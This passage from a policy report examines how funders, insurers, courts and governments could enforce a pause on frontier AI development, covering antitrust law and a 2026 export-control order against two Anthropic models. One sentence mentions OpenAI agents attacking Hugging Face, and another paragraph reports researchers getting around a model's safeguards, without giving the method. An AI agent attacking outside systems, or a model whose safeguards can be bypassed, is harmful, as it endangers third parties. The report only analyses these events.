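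Some large funds keep lists of companies whose shares they refuse to own. Norway's sovereign fund, for example, excludes makers of certain weapons. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that selling shares for ethical reasons had raised the affected companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Other investors buy the shares at almost the same price. Exclusion would matter more when a developer sells new shares, because it would raise less money if large funds stayed away.

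### Insurers

An insurer could refuse to pay for harm caused by a model that the developer trained in breach of a pause. This would have little effect as long as developers have so little insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is about what its recent operating losses amount to in two and a half days. The insurer might also learn of the breach only when somebody claimed for damage, long after the training run.

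Insurance for data centres and directors could have more effect. Lenders normally require a data centre's owner to insure it, so cancelling the policy could put the owner in default on its loan. Directors rely on liability insurance to protect their own savings. If that insurance excluded knowing breaches of a pause, directors who approved a breach could have to pay for their losses themselves, because Delaware law lets a company cover those losses only if the directors acted in good faith.

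### When a lack of money starts to matter

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That is about $3.6 billion a month. The loss differs from cash spent, as *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) points out. It excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which uses no cash. Operating losses generally include the gradual write-down of equipment a company has already bought, but not the full price of new equipment.

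A rough estimate of how long a developer can manage without new funding is

months = cash reserves / monthly cash shortfall

If OpenAI's cash shortfall were $3.6 billion a month and it had $50 billion in reserve (an invented figure), the money would last about 14 months. A cautious board might want to keep six months of cash in hand, so it would feel pressure after about eight months. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example takes only 29 days. Withholding money could therefore stop OpenAI from expanding next year, but probably not from finishing a run it has already paid for.

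Anthropic is much harder to pressure because it may have close to $250 billion in reserves. Its initial public offering in November 2026 came to $93.5 billion, including additional shares that the managing banks bought afterward. Anthropic (2026) reported that $91.6 billion of this went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. The company raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares to seven business partners, which brought its proceeds to about $117.6 billion before fees. Mowshowitz put its earlier reserves at $131 billion.

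Anthropic's losses are also small. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, about $190 million a month. No funder could stop the company soon by refusing its next request for money. Investors would have had more influence if they had set conditions before the listing.

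Funding conditions would affect competitors unequally. They could restrain OpenAI within about a year, but Anthropic could continue for much longer, and Google can fund its AI laboratory from Alphabet's profits of more than $100 billion a year. A pause that relied on funders alone would handicap the company with the least cash while its rivals remained free to keep developing AI.

### Debts that a pause would strain

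A pause can also make it harder for a developer to pay for compute it has already ordered. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, or $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than the $5.7 billion it earned each month in the third quarter.

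Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must make some of these payments even if it leaves the capacity idle. The minimum is $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. If a six-month pause left half of the compute due in that period idle, and none of the payments depended on use, Anthropic would pay about $18 billion for compute it did not use.

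Selling the spare capacity to customers would reduce the loss, but there may be a lot of capacity to sell. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so research and development took about 80% of the total. Many customers can also cut their use or leave at short notice, while Anthropic's own commitments last for years.

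*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Data-centre owners borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay the rent, so if it missed payments during a pause, they might miss their own. *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (Tech Times, 2026) argues that each new data centre and chip order makes collective restraint harder for this reason. The lenders needed to enforce a pause would therefore have reason to lobby to end it early.

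Some contracts are easier to end or delay. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion for compute over three years, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX's filing, as reproduced by Willison (2026), puts the price at $1.25 billion a month, so the notice period would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion. The payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft fall due only as they deliver the capacity, so the three companies could ease the financial strain by delivering later.

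New loan and data-centre contracts could state that obeying a pause is not a default, and could move payment dates back by the length of the pause. Lenders and data-centre owners would then bear part of the cost and would charge for the risk. But developers would be less likely to have to choose between breaking the pause and going bankrupt.

### Suppliers and sovereign funds that own shares

Seven partners bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They include the companies best placed to deny Anthropic chips or cloud service. Their shares carry no votes, so they cannot use them to make Anthropic comply, but they would lose money if enforcement lowered Anthropic's value. Broadcom has an especially strong reason to keep Anthropic in business because it sells the chips, owns shares and guarantees most of the June financing.

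Suppliers also invest in developers that promise to buy from them. Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in return for an investment of up to $25 billion. Amazon could withhold an instalment to enforce a pause, but it would risk losing those sales. Microsoft and Nvidia likewise invested in Anthropic when it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). These shareholdings also affect the suppliers' reported profits. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune report that about half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from the rising value of their Anthropic shares.

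Sovereign funds answer to governments, so they might enforce a pause even at a financial loss. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led one of Anthropic's funding rounds, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that joined a pause could order its fund to withhold money from anyone who broke it, but the fund of a government that stayed out could replace the money that other investors withheld. The United Arab Emirates wants to become a centre of AI computing, which gives it a reason to keep investing.

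### What directors are allowed to do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts seldom overrule a decision that directors made in good faith and on good information, so a board could join a pause if it believed racing would hurt the company in the long run. Directors cannot knowingly break the law for profit, so a pause with legal force would bind them more tightly than a voluntary one.

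Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to value the shares less.

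The duty allows directors to accept a costly pause but does not require it. Members of the public cannot sue if directors ignore the stated benefit. Shareholders can sue if they hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Many investors could meet the $2 million test, but a court would probably defer to the board whether it had chosen to pause or to race.

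OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security matters: they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general secured this rule when the company restructured in 2025. Investors could ask other developers to adopt it as a condition of funding. The rule would be most useful before a breach, when the board decides whether to approve a training run.

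Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees could in principle choose directors committed to a pause. Mowshowitz doubts they would, describing the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

OpenAI's history also shows the limits of formal control. In November 2023, the board of its parent non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, although no investor had a vote on the board. A board that tried to impose a pause might face similar pressure if the company's funders and staff opposed the pause.

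### What investors have asked for so far

No investor is publicly known to have required a frontier developer to join a pause. Some investors have set milder expectations. In 2023 a group of venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments to encourage responsible AI practices in the companies they fund, and the manager of Norway's sovereign fund published what it expects of companies that develop or use AI.

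Investors also kept funding Anthropic after it weakened its promises. In February 2026 the company removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy, according to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and it raised $30 billion the same month. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later warned buyers of its public shares of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning would make it harder for those buyers to complain that a pause had come as a surprise.

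Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown did not prevent a successful share sale. Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes, but sold 980 million at $83 in the base offering. The price fell below $83 the following week. On November 30, when the company announced a delay to its next model, the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. Many things affect the price of a newly listed share, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

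Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that some start-ups were worried about the two companies' pledges to slow down. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Losing customers could hurt a developer sooner than investors withholding money, especially if only one developer slows down. In a coordinated pause, customers would have fewer alternatives.

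### Conditional credit in the Brazilian Amazon

Brazil has tested whether lenders can enforce a rule that officials struggle to police. From July 2008, its central bank required banks to see proof that borrowers complied with environmental and land-title rules before granting them subsidised farm credit in the Amazon. The requirement applied to all banks, so none could win customers by ignoring it.

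*Does Credit Affect Deforestation?* (Juliano Assunção and colleagues, 2013) compared municipalities inside the region with others just outside it. It estimated that the rule reduced lending by about $1.4 billion between 2008 and 2011 and prevented the clearing of more than 2,700 square kilometres of forest, leaving deforestation about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. The effect came mainly from areas dominated by cattle ranching.

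A financial regulator could copy this design by requiring every bank to see an auditor's certificate before lending to a frontier developer or to a company that leases it chips. That would stop lenders undercutting one another, at least within one country. But many ranchers relied on subsidised credit, whereas a developer can also sell shares, borrow abroad or spend its reserves. A 15% reduction would also help a pause much less than it helps forests, because a single prohibited training run could restart the race.

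## Keeping joint refusals within competition law

Brazil's central bank gave every bank the same rule, so the banks did not need to agree among themselves. Without such a rule, developers would have to agree with one another to pause development, or cloud companies and investors would have to agree to withhold computing power and funding. In the US, such agreements between competitors may break antitrust (competition) law, even if their aim is safety.

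On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The four want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

### How US courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, which may be informal. The court then applies one of two tests.

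Most agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff does so, the defendants can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit.

A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without weighing benefits against harms. Whether the per se rule applies often decides the case, because defendants under it cannot argue that their agreement did any good.

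The Justice Department can prosecute clear-cut cartels, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Injured customers can sue for three times their loss. If a six-month pause deprived 20 million subscribers of improvements worth $5 a month to each of them, they would lose $600 million. The damages would be $1.8 billion, and any one of the companies could have to pay the whole sum.

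### Developers that agree to stop

Developers that agree to pause promise their rivals not to build or sell new models for a time. Felstead argues that a court could therefore treat the pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se. The Justice Department has applied antitrust law to slower research before. In 1969 it sued the American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. Their alleged agreement made the public less safe, and a pause is meant to make it safer, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider that difference.

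Felstead applies this analysis to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which several companies stop work if one model fails a safety test. The legal risk depends on which version of it the developers choose.

| Version | How the pause starts | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to stop after a failed test | High, with a real chance of per se treatment |
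| Shared auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses | Lower than for a formal agreement, but one company's failure still halts another's work |
| Legal duty | A statute requires developers to stop | The problem largely disappears |

Separate contracts with a shared auditor may not protect developers from antitrust liability if each signs only because its rivals do. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each accepted on condition that the others did too. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another.

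Felstead's central point is that the same features that make a pause work also help prove an unlawful agreement. A written commitment shows that the agreement exists. If developers must notify one another of failed tests, each one's output visibly depends on its rivals' results. Verification resembles the monitoring that cartels use to catch members who cheat, and penalties show that the companies meant their promises to be binding. Developers could lower the legal risk by leaving these features out, but they would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

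The September lawsuit shows how little evidence a plaintiff has without them. It relies mainly on the public posts in which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. It also cites the July staff statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). None of these sets a limit, a date or a penalty, so they are weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when competitors lobby for a law that would reduce competition.

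### Why a safety defence may fail

Developers would want to argue that the pause prevents a disaster. They could not make that argument under the per se rule, and a court might refuse to consider it even under the rule of reason, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and that defendants could not reopen that question in court.

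One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that agencies arguably cannot offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. The expert also fears that if safety could justify a restraint, other fashionable social goals would be used to justify restraints too.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The point about third parties is weaker, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and that did not persuade the Court. The scale of the harm is a better distinction, but judges would have to accept a contested forecast to rely on it.

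Developers might do better with an argument about competition itself. Under an R&D compute cap, they would move chips from research to customers, who would get more service and perhaps lower prices. A court applying the rule of reason could weigh this against the loss of better models. To avoid the per se rule, developers could cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. The NCAA still lost, and developers would find it harder to argue that their product needs joint restraint, since they have been selling it without any.

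### Cloud companies that refuse the same customer

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to cut off any developer that broke a pause, their agreement would be a group boycott. The Supreme Court once condemned most group boycotts per se. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) it has reserved that treatment mainly for groups that have market power or control something their target needs in order to compete. The three companies have about 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and a frontier developer without its own data centres could hardly replace them. Google and Microsoft also compete with the developers they would be refusing, which makes the boycott harder to defend.

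Good intentions have not protected earlier boycotts from competition law. In the 1930s an association of dress designers, saying it wanted to stop theft, refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and ran its own tribunal to decide which shops were guilty. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against the association, describing it as an "extra-governmental agency" that made and enforced its own rules. Cloud companies that policed a private pause could be described the same way.

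In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled illegal a boycott by lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., who had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation. The Court distinguished their boycott from a civil rights boycott it had protected in 1982, whose organisers sought no commercial advantage over the businesses they boycotted. Google could gain commercially from a halt to Anthropic's training, so a joint refusal that included Google more closely resembles the lawyers' boycott.

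*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) suggests that a legal mandate can help defend a joint refusal if it comes with a fair procedure. The exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and refused to explain why. Federal law gave the exchange some power to regulate its members, which might have justified the order, but the exchange lost because it had given the firms no notice or hearing. Under a statutory pause, a developer should be told the evidence and have a chance to answer it before a long suspension.

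### Investors and lenders that set the same condition

Lenders to a single project can normally agree on the terms of their shared loan, because the loan could not exist otherwise. A pause covenant in such a loan should therefore carry little antitrust risk. The main risk arises when competing lenders or investors agree to demand the covenant in all their separate deals.

A lawsuit over coal shows how that could go. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which each own shares in several competing coal companies. The states say that the three used those shares and their membership of climate alliances to press the companies to produce less coal, and that this raised energy prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a statement supporting the states' legal theory. The asset managers deny the claims.

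In August 2025 a federal judge let the states try to prove most of their claims. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, but BlackRock and State Street did not join the settlement. The pressure broke up investor alliances before the case was decided. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its activities in January 2025, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed that October.

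A joint campaign by AI investors would look much like the one the states describe, because funds such as MGX own stakes in several competing developers and would be asking all of them to produce less. A shareholder that uses its shares to reduce competition can also lose the legal exemption for shares bought "solely for investment". An investor is safer when it sets its own funding conditions and does not discuss them with other funders.

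### Firms that decide alone

Since 1919 the Supreme Court has recognised that a company may generally choose whom it deals with, as long as it decides independently and is not trying to create a monopoly. Developers may each pause, and cloud companies may each refuse a customer, even if they can see competitors doing the same, because parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement.

Courts look for additional evidence of an agreement, such as private meetings or conduct that would be against a company's interest unless its rivals joined in. A pause usually fits the second description, because a developer that paused alone would lose ground to its rivals. If two developers stopped in the same week, a plaintiff could argue that only an agreement explains it. Each company would need records showing that it had its own reasons for stopping, such as a failed safety test.

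Conditional offers carry some risk too. In 2010 the FTC took action against U-Haul, a truck rental company, for inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors, even though the competitor had not agreed. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to pause if others verifiably did could look like a similar invitation to limit output. But the statement was also a public contribution to a policy debate, which makes a case against Anthropic much less likely.

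### The test in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements between companies that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, which for Alphabet would be more than $40 billion.

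An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions in Article 101(3):

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

EU competition law leaves more room for a safety argument than US law does. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by producers with more than 90% of European washing machine sales to stop making the least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

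Developers could argue that their customers share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, and that joint restraint is indispensable because a developer pausing alone would only change who leads. They would find it harder to show how large the benefit is, because nobody can estimate it as well as a washing machine's electricity use. A pause by all frontier developers might also eliminate competition to build better models while it lasted. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance. The Commission might not be sympathetic, since the EU's antitrust chief has said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

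European regulation avoids some of the problem by placing duties on each company separately, so developers do not have to negotiate them with one another. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the Act does not order them all to pause together.

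### Ways to make coordination lawful

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin building confidence that companies were developing AI safely. Both may be right, because companies can publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators without a waiver, but a binding promise to stop is much riskier legally. A waiver covering only conversations would not protect such a promise.

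| Route | Who must act | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from customers and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Some | Little |
| Advance review letter | Justice Department or FTC | Good for the plan described, while the letter stands | None |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President or a delegated agency, and the attorney general | Yes, within the approved terms | Yes, within the approved terms |
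| Statutory exemption | Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, if it also covers state law |
| Legal mandate | Congress, or an agency with the power | Yes, for what the law requires | Yes, for what the law requires |

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into possible new ones (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them for clear safe harbours, which would define the kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity that the agencies would not challenge.

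Uncertainty may already be limiting such work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, and Felstead suggested in Lawfare that they may have done so because they feared scrutiny. Joint testing is much easier to defend than a pause, since it adds to what the companies know without reducing what they sell. Felstead wants the guidelines to go further and specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Even then, customers and state attorneys general could sue.

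Before acting on a plan, companies can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, both agencies promised to answer health-related requests within seven days. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance or letters of this kind. A letter would suit a specific plan with a named auditor and a fixed end date. It would not stop a lawsuit like the one that subscribers filed in September.

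**Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.** Section 708 of this 1950 law allows competitors to cooperate under supervision. The president, or an agency acting for the president, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The agency then brings the companies together to draft an agreement. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose.

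Companies could decline to join a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but those that joined and kept to it would gain a defence against federal, state and private antitrust suits. In an emergency, they may also have a defence if following the agreement made them break a contract, which could help a cloud company that cut off a customer. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, whereas a pause would restrict it, so officials would have to explain why stopping AI work helps national defence. They could cite the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

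**A statutory exemption.** *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The idea has since met strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act would be a poor model for a pause. It protects joint research ventures from triple damages, but generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research.

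Felstead calls a legal mandate the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. The law would require each developer to stop and each cloud company to refuse service, whatever the others thought. The companies would lose this protection if they agreed to do more than the law required, such as pausing for longer. Pending bills could provide a mandate, but none had become law by early December 2026.

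Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That seems right for testing and sharing information about incidents. But for a pause with penalties, only the last three routes offer protection against private lawsuits, and all three depend on politicians or officials who want a pause.

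### The danger of sheltering a cartel

Opponents of an exemption suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal view, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

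Companies have misused safety rules before. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential American fire safety code and vote to keep plastic conduit out of it. The association rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel producers had no immunity from antitrust law. AI developers could similarly set a safety threshold that their own models passed and a newcomer's failed, or use meetings about a pause to discuss prices.

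An exemption for joint refusals could include safeguards against collusion and the exclusion of newcomers. Independent experts could set the thresholds, and newcomers could join on the same terms as established developers. Companies could send their test results and compute records to an auditor, so that they would not see one another's plans. A government lawyer could attend and record every meeting, and the exemption could not cover discussions of prices, pay or customers. It could also expire after a short period, so that the companies would have to justify renewing it. These safeguards would make ordinary collusion harder, but would not remove the advantage that the current leaders gain from a pause.

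In 1990 Congress passed a similarly narrow exemption. It gave television companies three years to agree on voluntary guidelines for reducing violence in their programmes, but did not protect any agreement that resulted in a boycott. An AI exemption on that model would let developers write a common standard for pausing, but cloud companies and investors would still need a government order to jointly cut off a developer that ignored it.

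## Using existing government powers to stop AI work

A government order to stop would spare developers most of the antitrust risk, but officials need a legal power to issue one. By early December 2026, neither the US nor the EU had passed a law designed to pause AI development, so officials would have to rely on existing powers. Most of these apply when a company sells or exports a product, but a pause has to take effect earlier, while a developer is training a model or using an unreleased one for AI research.

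| Power | Training | Internal use | Release | Speed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Only foreign nationals' work | Only by foreign nationals | Yes, in practice | Hours | Blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act orders | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Days to weeks | Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, to get more access |
| US emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign link | Only with a foreign link | Mainly to foreign customers | Days | Sanctions on some cloud services |
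| US government purchasing | Only if a contractor accepts the condition | Only if a contractor accepts the condition | Only if a contractor accepts the condition | Days to months | President told agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Permits and power connections | Only by limiting data centres | Only by limiting data centres | No | Months to years | Limits based on land, pollution and electricity supply |
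| EU AI Act | No direct power | Mostly no | Yes | Probably months | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| Chinese law | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Days | Routine checks on public chatbots |

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) explained that Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected users because of the model's hacking abilities. According to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

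On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign nationals access to either model, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was sending Fable a test message about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

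On June 26 Commerce let a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained blocked. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, Commerce withdrew it for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic also said it would coordinate with the government before offering Mythos 5 to more partners, so officials kept some influence after the order ended.

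### Whether export law covers access to a model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department had regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

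Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the department cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a weak basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese.

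Lawyers also dispute whether answering a customer's question is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks export law most clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce could argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but not all access unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

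Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another argument for the government, that access might amount to handing over the technology because a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the US exclude software in the form that computers run, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the risk of copying should count for more with AI models. In January the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked this power.

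No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have it cancelled but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 statute also makes such suits harder by exempting most export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

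### How the government reached its decision

The order was fast partly because few people had to approve it. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through such a review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but Kessler said the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call.

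The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks said the method could let people use Fable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

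Commerce did not apply the same standard to everyone. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but outsiders could not rule that out without a published standard. Such suspicions would badly damage a coordinated pause, because each developer has to believe that its rivals face the same rule.

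The episode also provides little evidence about whether a government could stop training. Anthropic's American staff could still use both models for research and train the next one. A similar order covering an unfinished model could take foreign researchers off the project, including some who work on making the model safe, while their American colleagues carried on. Compliance was easy to check in Anthropic's case because anyone could try to use the models, but a hidden training run can't be checked that way.

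### Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much softer executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

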